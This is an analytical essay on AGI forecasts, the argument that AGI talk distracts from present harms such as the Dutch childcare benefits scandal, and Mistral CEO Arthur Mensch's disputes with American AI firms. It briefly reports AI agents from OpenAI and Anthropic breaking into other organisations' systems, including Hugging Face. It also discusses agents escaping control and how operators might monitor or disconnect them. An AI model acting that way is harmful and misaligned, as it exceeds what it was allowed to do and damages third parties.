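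He traces the error to a symbol that changes its meaning. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D stands for the distribution of situations and human behaviours. In their proof, D can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, including the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which engineers design to be hard to reverse. It is well known that no learner can cope with every such distribution. But human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, so a learner can ignore patterns that involve illegal moves. Engineers also build helpful assumptions into their systems, as they did with the networks that first mastered ImageNet. The proof therefore does not show that human behaviour is impossible to learn.

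One answer is that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, because an efficient process has to generate it, as the brain presumably does. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant, but it still allows many distributions that have nothing to do with people. Another possible answer is that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so their behaviour might include some of the unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy doubts that this rescues the proof, because people have little working memory, and the patterns may become much easier to learn if the training data include the notes people make along the way. When people do carry out very complex algorithms, somebody has probably already written them as code that a learner could study. In a later paper, van Rooij and Guest again describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale. To meet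 the objection, they would need to prove that human behaviour itself is hard to learn.

Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, but it does not help the companies much. He doesn't claim that human-like AI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. The low bar is also a problem for the proof's supporters. Chatbots usually give plausible replies to questions, which a random string of characters almost never does, so present systems seem to beat guessing easily in ordinary conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that this success cannot extend to situations of real human complexity, but that is the part of the proof in dispute.

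Even a repaired proof would not refute most AGI forecasts, because the proof is about imitating people. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by the work it can do, and a machine could do that work without behaving like a person. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades with moves that no human would choose.

### LeCun and world models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds an alternative to language models and had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University (2026). In a talk at Brown, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human level "complete BS". He may be right, but he has a competing product to sell, so if commercial interest is a reason to discount Altman's forecasts, it is also a reason to discount LeCun's.

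LeCun's argument starts from how a language model learns, which is by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. He agrees that this produces useful systems for code and mathematics, because language consists of a limited number of separate symbols. But the physical world is continuous and noisy, and much of it is unpredictable in detail. To act sensibly in it, he says, a system needs a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. Someone about to cross a road, for example, imagines stepping out now, then imagines waiting a few seconds, and picks the safer option.

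The Taiwanese news site Anue gives the fullest recent account of the argument in *Turing Award winner Yann LeCun gives the next step for AI models*. LeCun says a language model can describe what might happen if it acted, but only by repeating patterns from its training text. He doesn't think making the model write out its reasoning solves this, because the model then picks the words that sound most like a good plan without working out how the world would change if someone followed it. Anue illustrates the problem with a question about whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Quite a few models recommend walking because it is so close, even though the car has to get there too.

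LeCun also compares the amount of data that language models and children take in. Yang (2026), in *Yann LeCun: AI trained only on text can never reach human-level intelligence*, reported his calculation on 30 November 2026 from a recent interview. The largest language models train on 20 to 30 trillion pieces of text, which is nearly all the public text on the internet and takes up about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and, at about two megabytes a second, has received roughly 115 terabytes through the optic nerve. The arithmetic is right, but each moment of vision is nearly identical to the last, so a terabyte of visual data contains far less new information than a terabyte of text. People born blind also reach human-level intelligence without any visual data.

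His alternative is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract summary of what will happen and leaves out the details that nobody could predict. A person who pushes an open bottle of water knows that it may fall over, but not in which direction or how the light will reflect off it. Anue cites a paper of March 2026 in which a small model of this type, LeWorldModel, succeeded in 96% of attempts at control tasks such as Push-T, which involves pushing a block into position. The idea works on such toy problems, but they are much simpler than having a robot tidy a kitchen.

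In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun repeated that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. According to the Chinese outlet Phoenix's *"AI godfather" Yann LeCun: next-generation AI must understand the real world* (2026), he said that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, though any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a Paris conference in July he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for data from industrial sensors and video.

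In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun says that agents must predict the consequences of their actions and that language models cannot do this. The poor driving he cites is good evidence that AI systems lack physical skill, but it doesn't show that they cannot plan at all. In the interview that Anue summarises, he also predicted that by early 2027 everyone would see the need for a new approach, though he did not expect the solution to exist by then. This prediction is about what people will think, so it could come true even if language models kept improving.

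### What AI researchers said in 2025

In the spring of 2025, critics could cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models. It did not specify a date, so someone who expected AGI in 2030 after one new idea could have given the same answer as someone who thought it would never arrive.

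The survey had 475 participants, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. About 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Participants chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. AAAI warns that these respondents were self-selected. In the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the share was 36%. If the questions on AGI drew similar shares, the often-cited 76% reflects the views of about 150 to 170 people.

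The panel behind the report named weaknesses including long-term planning, continuous learning and memory of particular events. These overlap with LeCun's list. But the chapter on physical AI says that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to building agents with human-level performance, which is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's position. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, before the results most relevant to the dispute today.

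### The record since then

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, in which a player has to discover the goal and the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on 3 September, both reported in the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Only the 62.7% score is comparable with other models' scores.

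These results count against the claim that systems built on language models cannot predict the effects of their actions, since a player without that ability should play badly. LeCun could fairly answer that a grid of coloured squares is much simpler than a street. He could add that companies now train their models by trial and error as well as on text. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

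FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's test of research-level mathematics. The best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43.

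Landgrebe and Smith object that models have seen test material during training, that the tests contain faults and that companies tune their systems to score well. They are partly right, since Epoch's correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much the software around a model affects its results. But wrong answer keys usually make a model look worse than it is, and these objections don't easily explain a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months on environments that the foundation does not publish.

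METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so nobody can read the recent trend from this series with confidence. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Succeeding half the time is also a modest standard, which few employers would accept from their staff.

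AI agents have done less well at real research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and AI has done better in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs that software can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

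The economic effects are smaller still. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so these figures are weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2028, but they count against the claim that it can already do most office work.

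### Fast and slow forecasters

Forecasters who have seen the same evidence still disagree by decades. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By contrast, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. People with a strong record in forecasting said 2047.

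Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI could build its own successor long before it met that standard. The institute also thinks its median expert has substantially underestimated progress on benchmarks. The forecasters who predict faster progress mostly work for AI companies, and they are extrapolating from measurements that no longer include tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

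### Grading von der Leyen's forecast

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, delivered on 20 May 2025, von der Leyen (2025) cited changing forecasts about AI to argue for a more flexible budget. According to the transcript from EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she said officials once thought AI would "approach human reasoning around 2050" and now expected it "already next year". She did not define "approach human reasoning", so any judgement of the forecast's accuracy depends on how the phrase is interpreted.

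| Reading of "approach human reasoning" | Evidence to late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Solves very hard, well-defined problems | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Met |
| Copes with unfamiliar puzzles nearly as well as people | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's features | Met only on a generous view of "nearly" |
| Completes long professional projects alone | METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours; researchers rejected both of the agents' papers | Undecided, with some evidence against |
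| Understands the physical world as people do | No car that can drive itself anywhere | Failed |
| Thinks in the way that people think | No agreed test, and a disputed proof that it is infeasible | Undecidable for now |
| Matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks (AGI) | Strong test scores, weak results in research and business | Not shown |

"Approach" is weaker than "reach", and reasoning is only one part of intelligence, so the first two readings are closest to what she said. The forecast did well on those readings. Two months after her speech, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was still only about 5%. The forecast has not come true if it is read as a forecast of AGI. She presented 2050 as an outdated estimate, but a year later the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still gave that date, for a much more demanding standard.

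Scientists accused her of relying on company forecasts. A good outcome does not refute that accusation, because Astra's scores in September 2026 do not show what evidence the Commission had in May 2025.

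## The argument that AGI talk distracts from present harms

Even if von der Leyen's forecast proves right, AGI could still be getting too much attention. The distraction argument depends on whether concern about AGI takes time or money away from work on present harms.

### The critics' case

In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making, published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks are serious, but object that superintelligence and AGI receive "outsized attention in the debate, while highly capable models already demand urgent governance". They argue that once people treat AGI as inevitable, the question shifts from what kinds of AI a society wants to how to make the coming superintelligence share human values, and citizens lose the option of deciding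 against it.

Loi and colleagues mainly criticize longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10 trillion people might live in the future and a research project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The project would then save an expected 10 million lives, more than any campaign against a discriminatory welfare system could help. Loi and colleagues reply that such probabilities are personal guesses, and that gains elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They also think longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that could erode democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against an existential threat.

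This is a fair criticism of longtermism, but people can worry about extinction without being longtermists. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive means about 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Critics have to dispute that probability if they want to dismiss the concern.

Others put more blame on the companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, contrasts AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he writes, instead talk up harms that have not happened yet, which makes current ones look small. He concedes that they probably had no secret plan and simply saw that the story worked. Tobias Osborne, a theoretical physicist at Leibniz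 University Hannover, also thinks that debates about superintelligent machines let companies escape accountability. According to *Focusing on future AI doom lets companies dodge responsibility today* (1001rss), he has in mind harm to workers, the climate and copyright holders. In its introduction to a piece on the campaign network European Digital Rights, the civil-society organisation European Alternatives complains that AI hype leaves "important human rights considerations in the dust".

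*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) makes an academic version of the argument, that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it disproportionate weight. The paper is in Oxford University's online repository, but only one of its five authors, Caesar Atuire, works at Oxford, and the lead author, Nancy Jecker, is at the University of Washington. They put the argument more bluntly in a blog post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Jecker also thinks it matters who leads the discussion. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, she remarks that most people in the technology industry need not fear that a sexist algorithm will refuse them a job or a loan. *AI and the falling sky* nevertheless ends by proposing to take existential risk seriously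 alongside other concerns.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-documented European example of a present harm comes from the Netherlands, where parents pay for private daycare and claim the cost back from the state. The tax authorities accused tens of thousands of parents of claiming too much and demanded repayments, sometimes of six figures, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*. Thousands of people fell into poverty or deeper into debt. Couples separated, and some parents died by suicide.

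In 2013 the Dutch authorities introduced a "risk classification model". According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it scored each application by how likely it was to be inaccurate. One of the model's categories was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The authorities used the scores to decide which parents a civil servant would check more closely.

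Officials, not the model, therefore found people guilty of fraud and calculated their debts. But being selected was harmful in itself. According to the trade site BTW Media, the parents then faced demands for documents, were labelled as suspected fraudsters, and had their payments interrupted.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face supervisory action, NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports. This figure covers every kind of supervision, so it does not isolate the effect of the model. According to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, the national statistics office found in 2023 that 71% of the parents accused of fraud were first- or second-generation immigrants.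 Measuring discrimination from that number would also require knowing the share of immigrants among all claimants. The Dutch privacy regulator established more directly that officials had broken the law by keeping data on the nationalities of 1.4 million parents. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 and imposed another fine the following April, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

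The algorithm can explain only part of the scandal. One mother, Chermaine Leysner, received a demand in 2012 to repay her allowance going back to 2008, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). The model did not exist until a year later. A parliamentary inquiry later described how fraud policy had hardened over many years and how the government, parliament and the courts had failed. The model helped direct an already harsh system at foreign parents. Amnesty's remedy addresses the model's role. *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, written by Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva for European Digital Rights, asks for a binding ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people as possible fraudsters.

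The scandal shows that a simple scoring system can help to ruin lives. It is not an example of distraction, though, because the authorities introduced the model ten years before the extinction statement, so AGI talk cannot explain their failure to notice the harm. Later events in other EU countries are better evidence for the critics. The Parliament Magazine reports that other EU countries have also used fraud-risk scoring, but no public authority there has investigated it in the same way. Those investigations would need lawyers, statisticians and political support, all of which are scarce.

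### What would count as distraction

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, says his heart is mostly with AI safety, but his paper *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) gives a neutral account of how warnings about extinction might affect attention to discrimination. If society has a fixed amount of attention for AI, more attention to extinction leaves less for discrimination. But if extinction warnings make people take AI more seriously in general, attention to discrimination might grow as well.

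Suppose officials at a ministry spend 100 hours a year on AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on existential risk. If the total stays fixed and they start spending 50 hours on existential risk, present harms lose 30. If publicity about AGI instead doubles the total to 200 hours and they spend 80 on existential risk, present harms get 120, which is 40 more hours than before but a smaller share, 60% rather than 80%. A critic who looks at shares and a defender who looks at totals could therefore disagree about whether present harms lost attention, even if both have their facts right.

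Calling AGI talk a "distraction" also assumes that the diverted attention is wasted. Häggström points out that if the risk of extinction is imaginary, there is a strong case for using the resources elsewhere, but if it is real, some diversion is justified. The distraction argument therefore cannot replace the scientific argument about how dangerous AI might become.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the argument into premises. As Swoboda and colleagues interpret them, critics claim that existential-risk talk raises investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Critics conclude that it therefore distracts from real harms. Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom work in Belgium, find little evidence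 that the talk has these effects or that the effects would distract from real harms. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, because its success both attracted money and made people worry. Uuk is not a neutral judge, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but critics would still need evidence to rebut the point about ChatGPT.

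The claim that AGI talk distracts from present harms needs separate evidence for public concern, news coverage, research money and lawmakers' time, because people can worry about two issues at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can hold two hearings at once.

### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on public concern directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

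The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, about either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

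Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. Not every experiment included all three questions.

The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

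| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
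| Impact if they occurred | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

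Six of the seven effects are positive, whereas the distraction argument implies negative ones, but only one of the six is significant. The only negative effect, a fall of 0.42 points in May, just missed significance. It did not recur in the larger June experiment, although that experiment had no British participants and so did not repeat the May one exactly. In every group, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them.

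The article's title makes a stronger claim than its evidence supports. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Critics can fairly object that reading five headlines once is very different from hearing about extinction for three years. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor or a minister has to choose between them. The first two experiments did force a choice by asking people to rank outcomes, but the article concentrates on the separate ratings. No one from continental Europe took part. Above all, the experiments measured what individuals thought straight after reading, so they cannot show what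 happens to a newspaper's front page, a foundation's budget or a parliament's agenda. They are still evidence against the idea that people forget about discrimination as soon as they hear about extinction. Häggström cites an earlier experiment by Friedrich in which participants who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on AI ethics.

### News coverage

Evidence about the news is mostly indirect. Häggström, like Swoboda and colleagues, relies on an analysis that Erich Grunewald posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to people who focus on existential risk than to those who focus on current harms. He compared Google searches before and after that spring's warnings and found that interest had risen in algorithmic bias, AI ethics and several of the industry's best-known critics.

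Grunewald also tried to estimate cause and effect. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 of a standard deviation and searches about the Algorithmic Justice League, an American campaign group, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The method assumes that no hidden influence affected both subjects, which he admitted was unrealistic. His data end in 2023, long before the resignations and break-ins of summer 2026.

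Search data are a poor substitute for counting articles, because people also search for things the news has ignored. A better test would count the stories about discrimination by AI and about human extinction caused by AI in a fixed set of European newspapers each month. Some stories would be hard to classify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a newspaper could have covered it as a warning about loss of control or, as Nuria Oliver would prefer, as a cybercrime that had already happened.

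### Research money

Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, has given $336 million to research on making AI systems pursue their developers' goals. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a liberal German political foundation, complains that a few billionaires have given hundreds of millions of dollars to organisations that study existential risk. In its view, the money has shaped the research agenda, public debate and political decisions.

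These sums would be a distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present AI harms, and effective altruists started from different priorities. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks why anyone following the movement's logic would "invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If the money would otherwise have bought nets, the people who lose out are those at risk of malaria. That is a serious moral objection, but it does not show that AI safety has taken money from investigations of welfare algorithms.

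Grunewald found that organisations working on current harms were still raising money in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million that August, compared with a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, but gave no timeline. He acknowledged that grants take months to arrange, so a slower decline in funding would not yet have been visible.

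Competition for public money is more plausible. Loi and colleagues mention the UK's Alignment Project, which has backing from governments as well as companies and philanthropists. A government that pays for research on controlling future systems could have spent the same money on checking its own welfare software. Even so, both kinds of research receive little money compared with the industry. Open Philanthropy's $336 million equals about 0.1% of private investment in American AI in 2025 alone.

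### Lawmakers' time

The distraction argument is most plausible for lawmakers, because a parliament has limited sitting days. Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, observes that democratic lawmaking takes time while hype speeds things up. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that talk of existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by late 2023. Kayser-Bril notes that a 2021 Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023.

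This proves that a new subject joined the agenda, but not that it replaced an old one. European politicians were also aware of the danger of distraction. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission, had said in June 2023 that discrimination was a more pressing concern than extinction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, while accepting that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

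Swoboda and colleagues take their counterexamples from the United States. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. These cases disprove the claim that legislators who hear about extinction always neglect everything else, but they are weak evidence about legislators in Brussels.

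The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 supports the critics better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald conceded that this was some evidence of existential risk crowding out present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than the loss of habitats. That may justify the organisers' choice, but present harms still got only a quarter of the roundtables. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice names loss of control, but not discrimination, among the risks that signatories must always assess.

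A researcher could test the claim by using committee agendas to count the hours spent on each subject before and after May 2023. Staff numbers at regulators would be even more useful, because a law against discrimination does little if nobody has time to enforce it.

### Shared and competing remedies

Swoboda and colleagues think that regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk. Legislators could adopt several measures that address both without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Auditors with a legal right to examine an AI system could test whether it treats foreigners worse and whether it deceives its operators. A duty to report incidents would give investigators a record of wrongful decisions about welfare benefits and of AI agents that escaped control. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent both kinds of harm, because they would have to pay for the damage.

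Loi and colleagues accept that work on extinction risk and work on present harms could help each other in theory. In practice, they say, this "complementarity breaks down" when people rank extinction categorically above present harms, because extinction will then take priority whenever money or staff run short. Swoboda and colleagues concede a conflict over training data. Someone worried about discrimination may want developers to remove biased and abusive material, but someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to make a powerful system safe.

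Häggström doubts that the hostility is mutual. He thinks nearly all calls for the other side to give way come from people who work on AI ethics, while safety researchers hardly ever object to ethics work. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who considers extinction the more serious threat but says that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Safety researchers' tolerance is only partly reassuring, though, because people whose own field is well funded have little reason to complain about other fields.

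Worries about extinction lead legislators to focus on the few companies that train the largest models, but Newsom justified his veto partly by saying that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. The Dutch tax office used a specialised scoring system. An audit could have found its citizenship category in 2013, but a law requiring audits only of frontier models would not have covered the system.

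## European AI companies against American warnings

Arthur Mensch of Mistral also wants the law to focus on specific uses of AI, though for different reasons. In November 2023, while EU negotiators were arguing about the AI Act, he published a post on X, which FrenchWeb's *Arthur MENSCH, CEO de MISTRAL.AI répond à la polémique sur la réglementation* gives in French. He supported strict product-safety rules for applications such as medical diagnosis and saw little value in the industry's voluntary commitments, but he opposed regulating the underlying models. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware", he wrote in the English original, which Willison quotes in part.

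Mensch also argued in the post that stricter duties for "highly capable" models would favor established companies. The negotiators were considering these duties partly to leave small companies free to innovate. He expected companies that could afford many lawyers to comply and go on building the best models, while newcomers would learn that they had no right to try. He added that the established companies were all non-European.

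Anyone who accepts this has reason to distrust warnings about extreme risk, because such warnings create demand for the rules. By June 2026 Mensch was accusing his American competitors of using fear to protect their monopolies, according to a summary of a franceinfo report in PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' 'fear marketing' on AI regulation*. He said they had called for regulation only after using the world's data to build their models.

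### What Mensch thinks the danger is

In April 2024, Mensch told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*, pointed out that Mensch also wanted light regulation in Europe, which might explain some of his scorn.

The remark is about the believers' state of mind, so it doesn't show what machines can or cannot do. Mensch's 2023 post came closer to a technical argument, saying that talk of systemic risk assumed exponential progress, whereas the "scaling laws" predicted diminishing returns and a need for new paradigms. These laws relate a model's prediction errors to the computing power used to train it. If errors fall in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05, for example, ten times the computing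 power reduces them by only 11%, and reducing them by another 11% requires another tenfold increase. Mensch was right that returns diminish. But a small drop in errors can separate a model that fails at a task from one that succeeds, and companies have since added training by trial and error, which arguably was a new paradigm and with which progress continued.

In the New York Times interview, he also forecast that AI would force workers to retrain "not in 10 years but more like in two". The two years ended in April 2026. That October, he told the radio station France Inter that jobs would change quite profoundly over the next five years, according to ABC Color. The two forecasts aren't identical, but the second gives a longer timeline, and Altman's European critics would have noticed a similar shift from him.

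During an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Mensch told Le Monde and France Inter that American companies' warnings of catastrophe were mostly diversionary tactics, used in a completely calculated way, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. He still considered extreme risks science fiction and thought the real danger was AI's enormous influence on how people think and vote. He described ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, as potential instruments of thought control, and found it revealing that their owners were the ones talking about extinction.

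Mensch offered no proof that the warnings were a calculated distraction. Amodei had recently published a 19,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warned that AI could displace millions of workers as well as escape human control. He would be unlikely to write about job losses if he wanted the public to forget what his products do to ordinary people.

The Italian site TecnoAndroid reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Mensch answered "Don't pace". Politico Europe reported on 24 September that European technology leaders and security specialists were calling the warnings hype. In a television interview on 29 September, Mensch said the American safety debate had become a cover for some competitors' negligence. He named nobody, but TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* took him to mean OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into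 other organisations' systems.

By then he accepted that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects. He wanted developers to address this through engineering, by restricting the tools agents can use, letting people monitor what they do, and blocking abnormal actions. In October he told France Inter that AI "is still software", that it runs on physical machines, and that its operators can disconnect it.

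Somebody can unplug every one of those machines, but only after an operator notices a problem. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The charge of negligence is also hard to reconcile with Mensch's politics. If two of the richest AI companies have been careless enough to break into other people's computers, and voluntary commitments have little value, the obvious remedy is a binding duty on developers. He could reply that laws against hacking already cover such cases, but those laws mostly apply after the damage is done.

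### The June 2026 suspension

Mensch has warned most consistently about dependence. At London Tech Week in 2025, he objected to American companies "having the keys" to the models that Europeans use. According to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* (2026), he told a French parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026 that the next two years would decide whether Europe kept any meaningful share of the value AI creates. He also advised the French army not to let Anthropic's Mythos scan its code, because the resulting dependence would be nearly impossible to undo.

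A month later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its most capable models, and Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide. The timing suited Mistral very well. Within days Mensch was at a G7 working lunch in Evian with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. The European Commission said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Mistral's new marketing chief, Brian Hall, thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting position.

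Mistral publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of its models. Customers can run these open-weight models on their own computers, so no foreign government can switch them off. The suspension showed the practical value of this, because a hospital or ministry that relies on a model in California can lose it through a decision in which no European had a vote. That risk exists regardless of when AGI arrives, and it applies equally to other software, such as accounting programs.

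The suspension is weaker evidence that Europe needs frontier models of its own. DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează* reports that the German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, which halved its costs and improved performance overall. An open-weight Chinese model on a European server is as safe from an American order as a French one. Mensch answered in Berlin in November 2026 that China, as well as the United States, might restrict exports. He called it a "complete trap" for Europe to concentrate on industrial applications and leave the most advanced models to others. After such a ban, a company could keep a Chinese model it already had, but it would not get the next version.

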